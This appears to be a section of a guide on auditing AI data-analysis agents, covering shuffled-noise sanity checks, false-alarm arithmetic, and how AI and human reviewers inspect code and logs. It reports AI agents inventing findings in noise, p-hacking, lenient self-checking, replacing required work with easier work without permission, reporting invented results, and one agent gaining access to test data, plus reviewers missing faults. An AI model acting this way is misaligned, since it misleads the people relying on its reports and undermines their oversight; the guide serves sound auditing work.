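Kucharski gave Claude the same file of simulated noise in a fresh session, after Claude had reported and then retracted a p-value of 0.019 in the first. Claude now reported that women had twice as many leisure activities as men (p = 0.0001) and that the link between screen time and physical activity reversed with age. It explained why each finding mattered and drew persuasive charts. Correcting for 25 tests, the number run in the first session, would raise the new p-value only to 0.0025, so it wouldn't have exposed the error. Comparing the two sessions would at least have raised doubts, because Claude hadn't reported either pattern in the first.

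In *Real signals or artificial stereotypes?* (May 2026), Kucharski labelled 2,000 simulated survey responses "UK", labelled an exact copy "US" and asked Microsoft Copilot how the countries differed. Copilot described differences in tone, intensity and wording. In a second test, Kucharski used the same 200 career statements for each of five countries. Copilot's keyword count gave identical results for every country, but it then reported that Italians were three times as likely as Britons to want a career in the arts.

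The result depends on the tool and its settings. The Decoder's *Why you shouldn't leave model selection on default in Copilot* describes a repeat of the careers test. Copilot's default mode and Gemini Flash 3.5 invented national differences, while ChatGPT and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote code to analyse the file and spotted the copies.

An agent that runs code can spot exact copies fairly easily. Frailey (2026), in *Don't Trust LLMs with Open-Ended Text Analysis*, found that Claude Opus 4.6 also passed this test. But when Frailey gave it 1,000 different responses with randomly assigned country labels, it reported "real but moderate" differences. The random-label test is closer to the problem in real data, where groups always differ a little by chance.

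All of these are demonstrations based on a few runs. They show that assistants can report patterns that aren't there, but not how often they do.

### Sanity checks that compare real data with noise

In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a systematic test. They had an agent running GPT-5.2-Codex answer a yes-or-no question about each of 11 published datasets, on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes).

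For each dataset, they created noise by shuffling every column separately. Each column kept its original values, but the values in a row no longer belonged together, so any remaining link between columns was due to chance. The agent analysed the real data and the noise 100 times each.

Each run also included one of five changes that shouldn't affect the answer:

- irrelevant extra columns
- generic column names, such as "feature1"
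- column names swapped with each other
- a statement that the answer is surely yes
- a statement that the answer is surely no

On the real data, the type of change explained less than 6% of the variation in scores for every dataset, so most of the variation came from differences between runs with the same type of change.

The researchers then applied two checks. The **Yes check** tests whether the agent's average score on the real data is reliably above 50. It uses a bootstrap, this time redrawing the agent's 100 scores 10,000 times. The p-value is roughly the share of the resulting averages at or below 50. The agent passes if the p-value is below 0.05.

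This p-value measures how consistently the agent leans towards yes, not how strong the evidence in the data is. With 1,000 runs instead of 100, an average score of only 51 could pass.

The **Overlap check** tests whether the agent responds differently to real data and noise. The overlap coefficient is the area that the two distributions of scores share:

overlap = ∫ min(f_real(x), f_noise(x)) dx

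Here f_real(x) and f_noise(x) are smooth curves that show how often the agent gives the score x on real data and on noise. The coefficient is 0 if the curves don't overlap and 1 if they are identical, and a value below 0.2 passes.

A simplified version groups the scores into three bands and adds up the smaller share in each. These numbers for the coffee question "Did the price increase reduce sales?" are hypothetical:

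| Score | Real data | Noise | Smaller share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 33 | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| 34 to 66 | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| 67 to 100 | 70% | 10% | 10% |

The overlap is 10% + 20% + 10% = 40%, or 0.40. The agent would average about 70 on the real data, so it would pass the Yes check but fail the Overlap check.

### What the checks found on 11 datasets

Five datasets passed both checks, five failed both, and one passed only the Yes check. These are six of them:

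| Question | Average score, real data | Average score, noise | Overlap | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do better-looking teachers get higher ratings? | 69.9 | 7.2 | 0.00 | Both |
| Do footballers with darker skin get more red cards? | 64.3 | 23.2 | 0.05 | Both |
| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 53.5 | 29.8 | 0.10 | Both |
| Do schools with fewer students per teacher perform better? | 55.8 | 17.3 | 0.28 | Yes check only |
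| Do people prepare less for hurricanes with feminine names? | 27.6 | 21.1 | 0.55 | Neither |
| Do people with children have fewer affairs? | 20.5 | 30.5 | 0.75 | Neither |

Rewolinski and colleagues conclude that a "yes" is not well supported in six of the 11 datasets. In five of those, the agent's average answer was already no, so the finding doesn't mean that the agent was usually wrong in all six. Of the six datasets where it leaned towards yes on average, only the one about schools failed a check.

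The danger is greater for someone who runs the agent only once, because every dataset produced a "yes" in at least some runs. For eight of the datasets, five to ten runs were usually enough to give the same classification as all 100. Questions with close results need the most runs. The schools question needed more than 50 and the mortgage question about 100.

Most of the "yes" answers on noise came from two mistakes. In some runs, the agent misread its own statistics. On the shuffled affairs data, it got p-values of 0.78 and 0.87, yet gave a score of 80. In others, it tried several tests and relied on the most favourable one. On shuffled data about chimpanzees cracking nuts, it tested age, sex and help from others, found a significant result only for sex (p = 0.012), and answered with a weak yes.

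Asking an agent how stable a conclusion is doesn't replace these runs. A second agent read each analysis and predicted how many of 100 repeats would give a higher score. The correlation between its predictions and the actual results was 0.34 on real data and 0.18 on noise.

The checks also don't show whether an effect is large enough to matter. When the researchers simulated outcomes in which the other variables explained 1% of the variation, the agent's average answer was yes for the football and mortgage datasets. The study used only one agent, which is now old, and its training data may have included the published datasets.

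### The shuffled-outcome test

A manager can run a smaller version of this test on the company's own data:

1. Make 20 copies of the sales file and shuffle the outcome in each one.
2. Give each copy to the agent in a new session, with the original request, tools and analysis plan. Don't mention the shuffling, and keep the real file out of reach.
3. Use a rule fixed in advance to record whether each report claims an effect.
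4. Divide the number of reports that claim an effect by 20.

In a file with one row per customer, the reviewer can simply shuffle the outcome column. The coffee file has many rows per shop, so each shop's whole sales history should move together:

```python
shops = sales["shop"].unique()
new_shop = dict(zip(shops, rng.permutation(shops)))

shuffled = sales[["shop", "date", "bags"]].copy()
shuffled["shop"] = shuffled["shop"].map(new_shop)
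shuffled = shuffled.merge(shop_details, on="shop")
```

The code assigns each sales history to a randomly chosen shop, then adds that shop's details, including whether its price rose. It leaves out revenue, which would reveal the real prices.

If the rows moved separately, an agent that wrongly treats every day as independent evidence could pass the test and still report false effects on the real file.

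If six of the 20 reports claim that the price increase changed sales, the estimated false-alarm rate is 6 / 20 = 30%. A single valid test at the 5% level would average one false alarm in 20. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 12% to 54%. Even so, an agent with a true rate of 5% would produce six or more false alarms in only about one of every 3,000 sets of 20 runs. Two or three false alarms would be much weaker evidence of a problem, and none would still be compatible with a rate of up to 14%.

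A high false-alarm rate makes the agent's positive reports less credible. Suppose half of the price changes studied by the chain affect sales, and the agent detects 80% of those effects. Then 94% of its positive reports would be correct at a false-alarm rate of 5%, but only 73% at a rate of 30%.

This test repeats the agent's whole process, including any searching missing from the log, so unlike a search-adjusted p-value, it doesn't require a list of the specifications the agent tried. If the original request was leading, the test also includes the effect of that wording. Repeating the test with neutral requests and with requests that favor the opposite result can help separate that effect.

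An agent that never reports an effect would pass this test. *DISCERN* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents can vet data and verify analyses, lists rejecting sound data among the reasons agents lost marks. The reviewer should also test whether the agent can find a real effect. To do this, they could make another 20 shuffled copies and subtract 5 bags from every daily record after 1 March in the shops labelled as having the higher price.

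With a standard error of 1.8 bags, the planned analysis should detect this fall in about 15 of the 20 copies. If the agent reports it in only five, its low false-alarm rate may just mean that it rarely reports any effect. The estimated effect of the real price increase is a fall of 3 bags, which the planned analysis would detect only about a third of the time, so even a careful agent would often miss an effect of that size.

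## Using people and AI reviewers to audit the log

A long run can leave more code and output than a person has time to read, but an AI reviewer can read it quickly. Lee and colleagues needed about 63 hours to grade the 135 papers in their benchmark, or 28 minutes each, while the agents had spent an average of 14 hours on each paper. However, AI reviewers miss faults and raise false alarms, and two can disagree about the same report. People still have to settle some questions, and the manager has to choose which ones.

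### What the report, the code and the log reveal

The p-hacked coffee report gives only the most extreme of eight estimates, but nothing in it looks wrong. A reviewer can see from the code that the analysis covers only large shops and leaves out Easter week, and can find the seven other specifications in the log.

| The reviewer has | Faults the reviewer can find | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
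| The report | Numbers that contradict each other, and conclusions that go beyond the confidence interval | Whether any code produced the results |
| The report and code | Typed-in results, and methods that differ from their description | Whether this version of the code ran, and what the agent tried before it |
| The report, code and full log | Discarded analyses, failed downloads and leading instructions | Work in other sessions, and anything the software didn't record |

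An agent's instructions can be especially hard to detect from its report. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, the prompt that openly encouraged p-hacking described the task as a stress test and told agents not to mention this in their reports.

Even a full log may lack the information that would expose an error, such as the true number of matching documents in Jeffries's tests of a search tool.

### How much the log improves detection

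Luo and colleagues measured how much it helps a reviewer to see the code and log. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash look for four kinds of fault in projects by Agent Laboratory and the AI Scientist v2. For each kind, they assembled 200 projects, half of which contained the fault. Some faults were too rare in the original projects, so the researchers planted them. For example, they changed the code so that the training data included the test data, then altered the log to match.

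The reviewer received either the paper alone or the paper with its code and log. In both cases, the prompt named the fault and gave rules for detecting it.

| Fault | Found, paper only | False alarms, paper only | Found, with code and log | False alarms, with code and log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy benchmarks | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Training on test data | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
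| Misusing metrics | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Reporting only the best results | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

With only the paper, the reviewer was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. With the code and log as well, it was right 74% of the time. They helped most in detecting training on test data, which is directly visible in the code. For selective reporting, the reviewer found twice as many faults but still raised about as many false alarms as it did with only the paper.

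As with charts, most warnings can be wrong if most reports are sound. Suppose 10 of 100 reports contain a particular fault. At the overall rates in the table, a reviewer with the code and log would flag about 8 of those 10 and 27 of the 90 sound reports. A flagged report would have about a 22% chance of containing the fault, and an unflagged one about 3%. If the reviewer had only the paper, a flagged report would be hardly more likely than any other to contain the fault.

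Checking a report for several faults raises the chance of a false alarm. If false alarms were independent, a sound report checked for all four faults would have a 77% chance of being flagged at least once.

Gemini 2.5 Flash is now old, so its error rates are weak evidence of how current reviewers perform. Luo and colleagues also didn't test the code without the log, so their results don't show how much each contributed to the benefit.

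### What newer reviewers find

More recent work suggests that a good AI reviewer with a complete record can do much better. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) planted errors in the records of their own research system, which saves every action and each version of the code. An AI auditor achieved an F1 score of 96.5%, which combines the share of errors it found with the share of its warnings that were correct.

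Scientists who worked with the auditor identified 14 times as many valid errors as those who reviewed the work by hand. The auditor also found at least one fault that nobody had planted, in which an agent had gained access to test data while developing a model. The team located the round where this happened, restored an earlier version, blocked access to the test data and repeated the work. These results come from the system's developers, who designed its records for auditing, so a reviewer with an ordinary, messy log may do worse.

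An AI reviewer that raises few false alarms can still miss many problems. In *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark of AI research tasks, GPT-5 inspected 46 runs for cheating. People confirmed every case it flagged, but it missed many others. A clean verdict from such a reviewer is therefore weak evidence that a run is sound, even though a flag is strong evidence of a problem.

Newer reviewers can also find many errors from the paper alone, provided that the errors are visible there. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. They ranged from small inconsistencies to percentages that added up to more than 100%. These are the shares that three models found in the astrophysics papers:

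| Model | One-sentence request | Detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 61% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% | 37% |

The choice of model mattered most, but detailed instructions helped the two weaker reviewers. Running code helped reviewers find numerical errors. Claude Opus 4.7 found 91% of these in the astrophysics papers when it could write and run its own checks, compared with 79% when it could only read the papers. Most of the 12 systems tested had a false-positive rate below 10% on unaltered papers. A better model, detailed instructions or the ability to run code would not help a reviewer discover an analysis that the paper never mentioned.

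### Why an agent's own check is weak evidence

Agents often report that they have verified their work. Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 runs from *Into the Unknown* and found lenient self-checking in 58 of them. In those runs, the agents treated a limited check as proof that they had met a broader requirement, or accepted a result despite evidence against it.

In 34 of the 64 runs, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement but recorded the shortfall or carried on instead of fixing it. In 21 runs, it replaced required work with something smaller or easier without permission.

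A check can miss an error if it relies on data containing the same error. Claude Fable 5's checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete because it relied on the agent's own incomplete schedule, and the agent still trusted this result when it later reviewed its work. The coffee agent could make the same mistake by taking its list of shops from the cleaned file. If that file contains only 35 shops, the check will report that all 35 are present.

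A check can also be accurate without showing whether the method works. In another run, GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that its method had missed an efficiency target and performed worse on all three additional materials. It then wrote the paper and checked that its experimental records were complete.

A reviewer should ignore general statements such as "all checks passed" and look at what each check compared and where the expected values came from.

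### How much reviewers differ

The same paper can pass with one AI reviewer and fail with another. In the regrading by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 passed twice as many of the 30 papers as GPT-6 Astra. The two reviewers agreed on 22 papers. Of the other eight, Claude passed seven and GPT-6 Astra passed one.

They did rank the groups of agents in the same order:

| Agents' developer | Papers | Integrity items failed, GPT-6 Astra as reviewer | Integrity items failed, Claude Opus 5.5 as reviewer |
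|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 13 | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Developers of DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM | 9 | 27.6% | 23.9% |

Compared with GPT-6 Astra, Claude was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents. This could be favouritism, but the differences between the groups of agents were small enough to be due to chance. The two reviewers also ran in different software with different access to files. Nobody determined which reviewer was right when they disagreed, so the test doesn't show which was more accurate.

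The rule for combining verdicts also makes a large difference. Of the 30 papers, 5 would pass if both reviewers had to approve, and 13 would pass if one approval were enough.

The same AI reviewer can also reach different decisions about the same paper. Lee and colleagues had each of these models grade the same 52 papers four times. GPT-6 Astra made the same overall integrity decision all four times for 87% of the papers, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 69%. Yet Claude was slightly more consistent on individual integrity items (93% compared with 88%). Under strict grading, one changed answer could reverse the overall decision. The manager should therefore read the individual findings rather than rely on the overall decision.

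### What an AI auditor can miss

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 audited the runs and rejected about a third of them. It read the full transcripts and scored each run on 13 points, such as whether the analysis suited the study design. The researchers gave it the transcripts because some agents in pilot runs had written confident reports of entirely invented results, and others had repeated published findings without analysing the data.

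The auditor, which was also Claude Sonnet 4.5, rejected 18% of that model's runs and between 26% and 48% of the runs by each of the other three models. Sonnet may have done better work, or the auditor may have been more willing to accept its own model's habits, and the rejection rates alone aren't enough to tell which.

The auditor also didn't consistently catch some errors that simple code can detect. In fewer than 1% of analyses, the agent confused the direction of the result, for instance by declaring a hypothesis supported when the estimate was in the opposite direction. The researchers therefore wrote a rule that compared the sign of each estimate with the predicted direction. A similar rule would catch a coffee report that gives an effect of +3 bags and concludes that sales fell.

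### When reviewers share a blind spot

Adding AI reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three reviewers misses 22% of faults, as Luo and colleagues' reviewer did with full access. All three would miss only about 1% of faults (0.22³) if their mistakes were independent, but 22% if they all missed the same faults.

Similar models are more likely to share mistakes. If the coffee agent wrongly treats daily sales from one shop as independent evidence, a reviewer that uses the same model may miss the error, so its failure to refute the agent's claim doesn't prove the claim. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an account of using AI agents in economic theory, warns that a flaw shared by the model proposing a claim and the model checking it would go undetected.

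Even a large group of reviewers can agree on a wrong answer. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 agents, including some assigned to attack such findings, unanimously agreed that a security flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, was real. One practical test then showed that the flaw didn't exist.

Using a reviewer model from another developer is a sensible precaution, although different models may still share errors because their training data is similar. Research cited by Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that a second model can catch errors that a model misses in its own work, but that the reviewer's ability matters as much as its independence. Where possible, the reviewer should run a test that could prove the report wrong, such as repeating the analysis with the correct standard error, instead of only giving an opinion.

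### Dividing the work

A practical arrangement has three stages:

1. **Ordinary code checks every report.** It compares row counts and file hashes with the originals, checks chart axes and confirms that the written verdict follows the agreed rule. A claim-to-evidence checker can trace some of the numbers. These checks are cheap and give the same answer every time.
2. **An AI reviewer then searches the log.** It needs the original request, the plan, the raw data, the code and the complete log. It should examine every run, because a monitor that waits for an error message will miss silent failures, as in Kaynar and colleagues' tests.
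3. **People settle disputes and check a random sample.** They should also personally check the few numbers that determine the decision, even if every earlier check accepted them.

The AI reviewer should answer narrow questions and point to the evidence for each answer. For the coffee report, one request could be "List every model the agent fitted that is missing from the report, with the log entry for each." A person can check that list in minutes, but the answer to a broad question such as "Is this report honest?" is much harder to check.

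People can't resolve every disagreement between AI reviewers. In Alfaqeeh and colleagues' study, the two reviewers disagreed on 438 rubric items across 30 papers, about 15 per paper. The person auditing the log should start with disagreements that could change the conclusion, such as whether the agent dropped five shops.

Some questions need a person even when the AI reviewers agree. Lee and colleagues asked scientists to compare the quality and impact of agents' papers with those of the scientists' own original papers. The grading rubrics covered 75% of the scientists' criticisms, and the AI grader agreed with only 64% of the criticisms covered. One scientist complained that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how it motivated the new method, but the grader had rated the paper's comparisons with earlier work as substantive. An AI reviewer can confirm that the coffee report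 discusses competitors, but someone who knows the local market should judge whether the explanation makes sense.

### How many numbers a person should check

Checking a random sample shows whether errors got past the earlier stages. If a share r of the numbers in a report is wrong, and a person checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one error is:

1 − (1 − r)^n

If 5% of the numbers are wrong, checking 20 of them gives a 64% chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.95^20). A 95% chance requires 59 checks.

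| Share of numbers that are wrong | Chance that 20 checks find an error | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 299 |
| 5% | 64% | 59 |
| 10% | 88% | 29 |
| 20% | 99% | 14 |

The formula assumes that the report contains many more numbers than the person checks. If a report has 100 numbers and five are wrong, checking 20 gives a 68% chance of finding an error, and checking 45 is enough for a 95% chance. The formula also assumes that the person recognises every error they check. In a long report, someone who recognises only 80% of them would need 74 checks instead of 59 for a 95% chance of finding one.

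The person should draw the sample with a random number generator after the report is final, so that the agent can't influence which numbers are checked. Sampling individual numbers is better than sampling whole tables, because errors often occur together. If all the errors are in one table out of ten, a person who checks two whole tables has only a 20% chance of seeing them.

The sample that a person checks should include numbers that have already passed the code checks and AI review, since this is the only way to find errors that both missed. The person can also check numbers that the earlier stages couldn't verify, but should count these separately, because they are more likely to be wrong and would inflate the estimated error rate.

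When a sampled number is wrong, the person should find the cause before checking more numbers. A typing mistake may affect one sentence, but a bad join could have changed every estimate in the report.
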